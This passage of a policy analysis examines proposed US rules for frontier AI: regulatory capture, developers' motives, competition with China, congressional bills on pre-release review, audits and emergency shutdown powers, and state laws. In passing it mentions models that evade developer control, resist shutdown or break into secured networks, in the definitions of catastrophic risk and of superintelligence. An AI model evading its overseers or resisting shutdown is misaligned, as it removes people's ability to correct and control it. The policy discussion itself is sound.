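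The claim that regulation protects incumbents is strong against a rule that covers every AI company but weak against one that covers only a few large developers. California's law on frontier AI places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts their number at about five to eight. If such a company hired 20 specialists at a total cost of $10 million, it would spend at most 2 percent of its revenue. A rule like this can help entrants, since it burdens only the companies they are trying to catch. Representative Pramila Jayapal, by contrast, has outlined a system in which every AI company would need a public charter, renewed every 10 years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the outline does not define "AI company".

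Exempting small companies leaves coverage incomplete. DeepSeek's V3 showed that a fairly cheap training run can produce a leading model, and a revenue threshold would also miss a new company with no customers yet.

Incumbents can also gain by influencing the rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies to technology companies George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture, which holds that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them and shape it for their own benefit. AI is especially vulnerable to capture because it changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials know less than the people they supervise.

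The evidence on whether regulation would serve incumbents is mixed. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) warns that calls for regulation by the heads of Google and OpenAI could cement their companies' position. But it also reports that Google and Microsoft tried to avoid rules by pressing the EU to regulate the companies that use large models rather than the companies that make them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that other groups might capture an AI agency, including lawyers, educators and media companies whose work AI threatens. These groups would want the agency to be too strict, whereas developers might want it to be lenient with them and strict with their rivals.

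Voluntary review has similar weaknesses, since the White House showed a draft of its framework to the largest developers. Small companies also had no say in the September accord, as the Cato Institute concedes. An article in Lawfare accepts that early access lets officials favor some companies over others, but argues that better cyber defense justifies this. Stout fears that only the richest companies could get through a voluntary review if it became a bottleneck.

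The best evidence would be a count of new frontier developers before and after a law took effect, compared with places that had no such law. California's law and the EU's enforcement powers are too recent for that. China's filings show that many companies can enter a market with mandatory review, but local subsidies helped some of them.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic want binding rules

OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in September 2026, and Anthropic has drafted a bill. Sacks attributes Anthropic's position to a strategy of regulatory capture, meant to frighten the government into rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* agrees, and also questions how independent the outside evaluators Amodei favors would be. It reports that Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. The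 worry about evaluators is reasonable, but no law required Anthropic to make that arrangement.

Amodei replied, in the post that Kahn describes, that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier developers and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost. He has also asked for regulation since 2023, long before Anthropic led the industry. This record and the decision to hold back Mythos Preview suggest some conviction, but they don't rule out self-interest. A company that already spends heavily on safety loses less than its rivals if the law makes everyone do so.

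Another reason Amodei gave in his September essay was that regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". A company that wants to be careful has a commercial interest in making its competitors equally careful. Such a level playing field need not harm the public or keep newcomers out.

The terms of Anthropic's draft are more revealing than its speeches. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), which relies on reporting by Politico, sets out the conditions under which the government could block a model:

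- The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent.
- It would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- It would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model's development or internal use, and the law might override stricter state rules. A company trying to shut out start-ups would be unlikely to choose such a high threshold, because few start-ups would reach it. An export-control order took Anthropic's models offline in June, and the draft would do more to protect the company from unpredictable officials than from start-ups.

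OpenAI's change of position fits the same explanation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports the company's earlier warning that even modest compliance requirements could "undermine our national security". Ball compares AI developers to the cryptocurrency industry, where even committed libertarians came to prefer clear rules after several years of unpredictable enforcement. Developers probably want predictability at least as much as an advantage over smaller rivals.

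Outsiders could test these motives by watching what the companies do when a rule would hurt them and help a competitor. Lobbying records show that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but not which clauses it asked legislators to remove. A self-interested company can still propose a good law. The opponents' motives deserve the same scrutiny, since developers and investors can profit from the absence of rules.

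### The lead over China

In Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, Sacks said in June that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". He concluded that an FDA for AI could make the United States lose the race. Later that month, after the government had restricted the leading American models, he wrote that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Koonin calls regulation that slows only Western developers "strategic abdication". He argues that if somebody will build these models anyway, it matters that the leaders are companies that courts and voters can hold to account.

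By Sacks's figures, a 30-day wait equals 11 to 17 percent of the American lead, and a 90-day wait a third to a half. If the relevant rivals are open models, which Epoch AI put four months behind, those shares rise to a quarter and three-quarters. The White House's nervousness about the 90-day draft is therefore understandable.

But a review before release shortens the American lead only in products on sale. American developers would have the new model throughout the review and could use it to build the next one. Under the June order, the government gets the model before any other trusted partner, so delaying public release need not delay access for the military or the intelligence agencies. Chinese companies would benefit mainly by winning customers who could not wait. Koonin's warning about slower development applies much better to requiring a license to train a model than to reviewing one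 before release.

He also argues that supervision works for banks because they depend on charters and deposit insurance, whereas an AI company could move abroad or publish its models' weights. But a company that moved would still want American customers, and a license could cover sales to them. Publishing the weights is a more realistic way to avoid supervision, though it would mean giving away a product that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

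Sacks also claims that China will not adopt the same constraints. China does have its own, including its mandatory filing, and an article in Lawfare therefore rejects the idea that Chinese developers compete without regulation. The article agrees, however, that heavy rules can entrench incumbents, and it cites Europe's weak technology sector as a warning. Sacks is still partly right, because an American license for every frontier model could be much more restrictive than a Chinese filing, which usually covers a whole family of models.

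To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare the gap between the two countries before and after a long American delay, and there has not been one. The 13-day wait for GPT-5.6 was too short to detect in a lead that Sacks himself estimates only to within three months. Data on whether customers switched to Chinese models while Fable 5 was offline would be more informative, but apparently nobody has published a careful analysis.

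### Discretion, rivalry and laws that can change

The flexibility that helps officials can unsettle companies. Ball argues that investors are paying for enormous data centers on the assumption that developers can sell to the whole world, which won't hold if officials can restrict a new model to a hundred approved customers. Even Castro worries that informal government influence would leave companies uncertain about what they may release.

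Financial figures do not yet show much damage. Kahn relays a report that Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in the summer, a period that included the shutdown of its newest models. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, and by October it was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to press reports cited by Common Dreams. Demand for AI may have outweighed the political risk. A better test would compare how the value of AI companies changed when officials intervened without warning with how it changed when a legislature passed a published rule, after allowing for other news.

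Competition creates a different problem for voluntary schemes. A developer that waits for a review loses sales to any rival that does not, so the least careful developer can determine how quickly the others release their models. Large financial commitments add to the pressure. Anthropic has reportedly promised to spend at least $518 billion on computing over the coming decade and can't cancel about 80 percent of it, so a long pause would be very expensive.

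Companies don't always give in to this pressure, as Anthropic's restraint with Mythos Preview shows. But in its own assessment of the September accord, Cato asks what would happen if a new laboratory reached the frontier and declined to sign, and the accord contains no answer. No leading developer is known to have refused the White House's voluntary review, so its effect on competition remains untested. If one did refuse and its sales grew while others waited, the case for a binding rule would be much stronger.

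Congress could also make a binding rule more flexible by fixing the duty in law and letting an agency update the threshold after publishing its reasons and giving developers notice. It could limit delay by setting a deadline after which a model is approved automatically, though this might let an unexamined model through. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose applying the law to large developers rather than to particular models. Officials would then not need a new definition each time the technology changed, and they could examine how a company uses its models internally. Ball has since suggested that the government certify several private auditors and reward the developers they approve, for instance with protection from some lawsuits.

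LawAI (2026) proposes "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI tools can do the work of complying with it. This would lower the burden on small companies and guard against regulating too early. The triggers suit rules about routine paperwork better than rules about dangerous capabilities, because a model could become capable of attacking a power grid before AI tools could do the compliance work, when the rule would not yet be in effect.

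## Bills in Congress that would make review a condition of release

On November 10, 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make the NSA's review of frontier models mandatory. Gottheimer is the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA. He had called the June order a step in the right direction but objected in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth".

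The act competes with several other proposals, and none has become law. The table compares six of them. The entries for the FRONTIER Act are based on the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The others are based on summaries by MeriTalk, Broadband Breakfast, Crowell & Moring (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026), Baker Botts (*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026) and Stan (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

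| | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Anthropic's draft | Senate draft | National AI Charter Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced bill | Introduced bill | Introduced bill | Private draft | Draft, with no published text in mid-September | Outline |
| Trigger | "Covered" foundation models | More than 10^26 operations, plus the developer's size for most duties | Superintelligence, defined by a list of abilities | Very large models from the largest developers | The most advanced models | AI companies and high-risk systems |
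| Tester | NSA | Private auditors | Not reported | Private evaluators | In dispute | Government facilities |
| Time limit | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | Up to 45 days for a first emergency order | Pause until a new agency exists | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Who can block | NSA, through its recommendations | Commerce secretary | Congress, through the act itself | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government | Federal officials |
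| If officials do nothing | Release allowed after the deadline | Release allowed | Pause continues | Release allowed | Probably release allowed | No release of high-risk systems |
| Penalty | Not reported | Up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order, and possible prison | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Civil penalties |
| Court review | Not reported | Generally only after a final order | Not reported | Before any block | After a block | Not reported |

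### From invitation to condition

Under the American AI Security Act, a release would go through these steps:

1. The Commerce Department writes regulations for covered models with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.
2. Before releasing a covered model for the first time, or after a substantial modification, the developer gives the NSA access to it. The developer also hands over information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
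3. The NSA has 30 days to assess whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It can take another 30 days if necessary.
4. The NSA makes recommendations, and the developer generally has to carry them out before releasing the model.
5. If the NSA does not complete the review in time, the developer can release the model anyway.

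The NSA would get only one extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

The bill uses the same agency, the NSA, and the same 30-day period as the June order, but it would make binding the advice that a developer can now ignore. This is a conditional form of pre-clearance, because the law would forbid release during the review but lift the ban if the NSA did not finish on time.

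The NSA would also issue recommendations instead of simply approving or rejecting a model, though this may not make much difference. If it recommended holding a model back until the model could no longer write working attacks, the developer might have nothing it could release. Much would depend on who decides whether a developer has done enough and whether the developer can challenge a recommendation.

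Gottheimer argues that the government should do the testing because outside organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it. Clearances matter for a classified benchmark, but the capacity argument is weaker because nobody outside the government knows how many models the NSA can test.

### What a missed deadline would mean

A full 60-day review would take up 13 to 20 percent of the useful life of a model that stays current for 10 to 15 months. Under deemed approval, which treats a model as approved if the reviewer misses the deadline, some models would reach the public without a completed review.

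The number of models released because the NSA missed its review deadline would depend more on staffing than on the length of the deadline. Suppose five developers each release three new models a year and two substantially modified versions of each. The NSA would have 45 reviews a year, and if each took 30 days, about four would be under way at any time. If the agency had enough staff to finish only 36 a year, nine models a year would be released without a completed review. Extending every review to 60 days would not help, because the same staff would still finish 36. Congress could fund more testers or narrow the definition of a substantial modification, which largely determines the number of reviews.

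The deadline would also favor quick cyber tests over slow laboratory studies. With 60 days, the NSA would probably have to judge biological risk from written questions and earlier studies, although the bill treats biological weapons as seriously as cyberattacks.

Officials might also get around the deadline. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market by asking for better evidence when her 60 days ran out. If the NSA could complete a review on the last day by recommending three more months of tests, deemed approval would give developers little protection. The law could prevent this by allowing the agency to recommend only specific safeguards, but then officials with a well-founded suspicion and no proof would have to allow the model's release.

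An earlier bill, S. 2938, would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without taking part in an Energy Department evaluation program and meeting its requirements. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who proposed a licensing framework in 2023, introduced it in 2025. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, a small sum for the largest developers. Anthropic's annualized revenue of $65 billion is about $178 million a day, so the minimum fine would take less than 1 percent of it.

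### An official's order or a judge's

The FRONTIER Act would let companies release models without prior approval, but the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or release if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve a weapon, a crime or cyberattack the model carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evaded control.

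The secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the secretary could skip this step if the danger was too immediate. The order would last up to 45 days, and the developer could request a hearing within the first 10 days. At the hearing, the government would have to show adequate evidence. The secretary would have 30 days to decide. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it repeatedly with a new finding each time.

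Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. If the government had used this procedure against Fable 5 on June 12, the provisional order could have lasted until July 27. The actual controls ended after 18 days, so under this procedure they could have begun and ended without a court examining the evidence.

The bill would still have given Anthropic more than it got in June. Even a provisional order would have to describe the danger, give a preliminary basis and list the conditions for lifting the order. Congress would receive a copy within three days. Anyone who willfully violated an order could face up to 10 years in prison, which would deter executives more than a daily fine would.

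The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The rule covers actions with that "purpose or effect", so a developer might use it against informal pressure like the request to delay GPT-5.6. But the government could avoid the rule by citing a different ground. With Fable 5, it might have said it wanted to keep the technology from foreign military intelligence.

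Anthropic's draft uses the same two figures for harm, but the Commerce Department could not block a model by itself. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model.

This order of events makes a mistaken or vindictive shutdown less likely. It also puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas a license puts it on the developer. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but officials would need convincing evidence from the start. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Officials could still use the power, because the test concerns risk rather than past damage, but this record suggests they could rarely meet it. A result on a practice network shows that a model can break in, but a judge would also want to know who was likely to use it, against whom and how soon. Court-ordered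 blocking therefore suits an attack in preparation better than an unreleased model that has done well on a test of dangerous abilities.

The Senate draft falls between the two. According to Stan, citing Reuters, it would let the government block certain unsafe models and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. It would also create a duty of care requiring companies to design their products to try to prevent catastrophic risks. In September, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating the draft with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not settled how much power the government would get or who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts.

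Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the government shut systems down after release but would not restrict release itself. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23. Companies would have to keep the ability to stop their systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to a gap in the bill's coverage, which excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that attack, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

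### Bans and charters

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the government set up an agency to protect the public. If that agency then decided which projects could resume, its permission would amount to a license to train.

The definition of superintelligence is the main difficulty. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, the criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to access secured systems without authorization, and to keep operating when a person tries to shut it down. Current models already help with AI research, and GPT-6 Astra broke into a hardened practice network in every completed run. If a model had to meet only one criterion, the ban could cover products that companies already sell. If it had to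 meet all of them, the ban might not apply until late, after testers had seen a model resist being shut down.

The pause would at least cover the danger during development, which a release rule does not. But it would bind American developers whatever their foreign rivals did, and it could last as long as Congress took to fund and staff the agency.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, which she released as a framework on October 1, would require approval for both companies and systems. Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, while a new authority would charter smaller ones. High-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities before release. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and federal inspectors could trigger a shutdown directly.

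Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, endorsed Jayapal's plan by comparing AI companies to banks, drug makers and nuclear operators, which have long had to meet public terms before doing business. The comparison better supports a charter from a regulator than one from Congress. A drug maker can show a reviewer that it meets a published standard, but a company that needs a vote in Congress also has to win over politicians, and the largest companies have the most lobbyists. The plan goes well beyond catastrophic risk. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would stop a company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, and put labor and public-interest representatives on company boards. Those rules may have merit, but each gives opponents another reason to reject the safety review.

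### Audits as a middle way

An audit leaves the decision to release a model with the developer. Obernolte and Trahan first proposed compulsory audits in June, in a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish risk frameworks and hire a licensed auditor. The draft would also give CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorize $100 million a year for it, 10 times its current budget, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

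The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft and divides developers by size, measured over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Register, publish a safety framework, and have an outside auditor check every year that it follows the framework |
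| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | All of these, plus continuing assessment by a federally licensed auditor |

The bill would bar a large developer from developing or releasing a frontier model without registering. To register, the developer would only have to file its names, addresses and owners and pay a fee. The bill gives officials no power to refuse a complete filing, so registration would not work like a license.

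A federally licensed auditor would have to judge whether a very large developer's controls are adequate, including for models the company uses only internally. This would go further than the September accord, under which an auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended. The auditor would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to answer any recommendations, and the auditor would have another seven to say whether the answer was good enough.

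The developer must respond to the recommendations, but the bill does not expressly require it to carry them out. This is the main difference from the American AI Security Act. A developer could reject the advice and release the model, and the government could stop the release only by showing an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would also have to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report, so customers and investors could see that it had ignored a warning.

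The standard is hard to apply. Controls are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Nobody can reliably estimate the benefits or the risk for a frontier model, so two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions, and a developer choosing between them would have a reason to prefer the lenient one.

To counter this, the bill would require Commerce officials to revoke an auditor's license if models the auditor had verified turned out to have inadequate controls. The auditor could keep the license by showing that it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it, which would give auditors a reason to put warnings in writing. But the bill would also protect auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of willful misconduct.

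The assessments would also start slowly. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the rules, and very large developers would not need a licensed auditor until a year after the department licensed the first suitable one. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and the department licensed that auditor in December, the requirement would take effect in December 2028. The department could raise the computation threshold but not lower it, so a model like DeepSeek's V3, which was trained with about a thirtieth of that computation, would stay outside the law unless Congress amended it.

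### What the states already require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. Only the Illinois law requires outside audits, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. Mondaq describes it as the first state law to require an annual independent audit. Virginia has told officials to study whether a system of independent auditors would work, without requiring anything of developers.

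California's law, SB 53, is the oldest of the three and the model for the other two. It lets developers design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence behind those practices, and gives state bodies some power to check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter rules.

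A year after California's SB 53 passed, basic choices about how to apply it remained open. According to the Carnegie report, these include which companies the law should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. The report also concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. These findings show that a disclosure law, like a licensing system, needs skilled officials. Without them, the state may collect frameworks and incident reports that nobody can check. The report also calls for measures beyond SB 53 to address AI systems that could automate AI research.

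### The dispute over state law

Developers and many Republicans would prefer a single national rule. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the June draft, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" that would slow American companies and help China. The argument is somewhat persuasive for frontier models, because a developer normally trains one model for the whole country and would have to comply with the strictest state's law.

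The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, but states could still have regulated how people use the models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The lawyer Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged it harmful on balance because it would override state law (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

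The FRONTIER Act's override covers fewer subjects but has no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the override applies to existing laws. If it does, Illinois might lose its audits for up to a year, because the bill does not delay the override but gives large developers a year to arrange their first federal audit. Congress could easily avoid this gap by delaying the override until the federal duties begin.

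Trahan now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Her revision would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further than federal law.

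### What could pass

Any bill that has not become law by early January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress begins, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) records an earlier Senate bill that would have created a review office and banned the deployment of risky models. Senators proposed it on December 19, 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later. Lieu hopes to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before it lapses too.

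Democrats will control both houses from January, with majorities that Lau and colleagues put at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The poll does not show which law they wanted, and many were probably thinking of data centers near their homes.

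Senate rules generally require 60 votes to end debate on a bill, so a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. To override a veto, it would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member voted, including those of 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Seven of the 26 founding members of a House AI safety caucus that began in November were Republicans, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026), but joining a caucus is much easier than voting against a president of one's own party.

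Trump's position is therefore decisive. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) says he opposes anything that could hold back the industry and favors "self-policing". He has changed course on AI before, most clearly when he signed the June order, but even that order included a clause disclaiming any license requirement. A compulsory NSA review would directly contradict that clause. He would almost certainly not sign bills that impose bans or charters.

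Audits, incident reports and a narrow emergency power have better prospects. The FRONTIER Act has 11 cosponsors from both parties, and Anthropic's draft shares much of its structure. Other bipartisan work is at an earlier stage. For example, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline on November 19 (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Sponsors could also attach a short provision to a bill that Trump would find hard to veto. Members of both parties are trying to do this with limits on chip exports in the annual defense bill.

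In the most obvious bargain, Democrats would get federal audits and an emergency power, and Trump would get the override of state laws that his administration has long wanted. But Trahan and Lieu are moving away from such an override, and Democrats will also control 30 governorships. Democrats may prefer to keep existing state laws and wait for a president who would sign a stronger federal law.
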